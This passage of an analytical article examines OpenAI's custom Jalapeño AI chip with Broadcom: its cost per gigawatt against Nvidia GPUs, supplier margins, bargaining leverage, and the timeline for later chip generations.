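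OpenAI is keeping the chip for itself, so it could buy less from Nvidia but won't compete for Nvidia's other customers. Fortune estimated in 2025 that the chips for one gigawatt cost about $35 billion, so filling 1.3 gigawatts with GPUs would have brought their makers roughly $46 billion. At a site with limited power, each Jalapeño rack takes the place of other hardware. But while demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can probably sell the same GPUs to someone else. The loss would matter more if demand weakened or if other large customers followed OpenAI's example.

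### Cost per token and supplier margins

Tan told investors that custom chips such as Jalapeño cost half as much as a GPU or less. The published figures support this for the chips alone:

| What the money pays for | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| AI chips in general (Fortune's 2025 estimate) | $35 billion |
| Jalapeño's first phase ($18 billion for 1.3 GW) | $14 billion |
| Broadcom's AI products (an analyst's estimate on the September call) | $11–12 billion |
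| Anthropic's first TPU deployment, as financed | $35 billion |

The last row shows why the saving on a complete system is probably smaller. Anthropic needed about three times as much money per gigawatt as Broadcom earns from its products, so other equipment or services must account for much of the cost. If chips made up half the cost of a system, halving their price would cut the total by only a quarter. Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño and Rubin about level on output per dollar. Their comparison includes the full cost of ownership, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's cost per token than Tan's comparison of chip prices.

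Lower supplier margins explain part of the saving on chips. Broadcom's semiconductor division had a gross margin of about 67% in its third quarter, so products it sold for $100 cost about $33 to make. A supplier with a 75% margin would charge $132 for the same products. Buying from Broadcom would then save 24%, well short of half. The rest would have to come from a cheaper design, such as a package with one compute die instead of two. OpenAI also has to pay its own chip designers, a cost it can spread over more chips as production grows.

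### Bargaining power

Jalapeño may also save OpenAI money on other companies' chips, because suppliers have more reason to lower their prices if a customer can move work elsewhere. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, writes that a choice of providers helps the company "maintain pricing discipline", and TechInsights expects Jalapeño to give OpenAI leverage over Nvidia. A 5% discount on 5 gigawatts of chips at $35 billion per gigawatt, for example, would save $8.75 billion, nearly half the reported cost of Jalapeño's first phase.

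The published benchmark results make the threat to switch more credible, but it still has limits. OpenAI can't use Jalapeño as an alternative when it buys hardware for training, and suppliers have little reason to offer discounts while they can sell everything they make. Jalapeño also creates a new dependence on Broadcom, which supplies the chips and is arranging the financing. Brady asks whether customers across the industry with such close financial ties to their suppliers can still shop around.

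### Wider sale and later generations

In August, Ho told Axios that OpenAI needed so many of the chips that it couldn't imagine when it could sell any. On 28 September, Roach reported a statement that left slightly more room for a broader rollout, but OpenAI expected to have its "hands full" with Jalapeño for "a good long time". Outside customers would also need software and technical support, which OpenAI's engineers currently provide only for the company's own systems.

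OpenAI and Broadcom are working on two more generations of the chip. Tan said in September that the second generation was approaching tape-out and the third was in development. Neither company appears to have published specifications for them.

OpenAI planned to deploy the first Jalapeño systems about 13 months after tape-out and expects most of the output about two years after it. If the second-generation chip tapes out around the end of 2026 and keeps the same pace, its first systems would be ready around early 2028 and most of its output would come near the end of that year. Jalapeño would then have to provide much of the 5 gigawatts planned for 2028, unless OpenAI and Broadcom can bring its successor into volume production faster.
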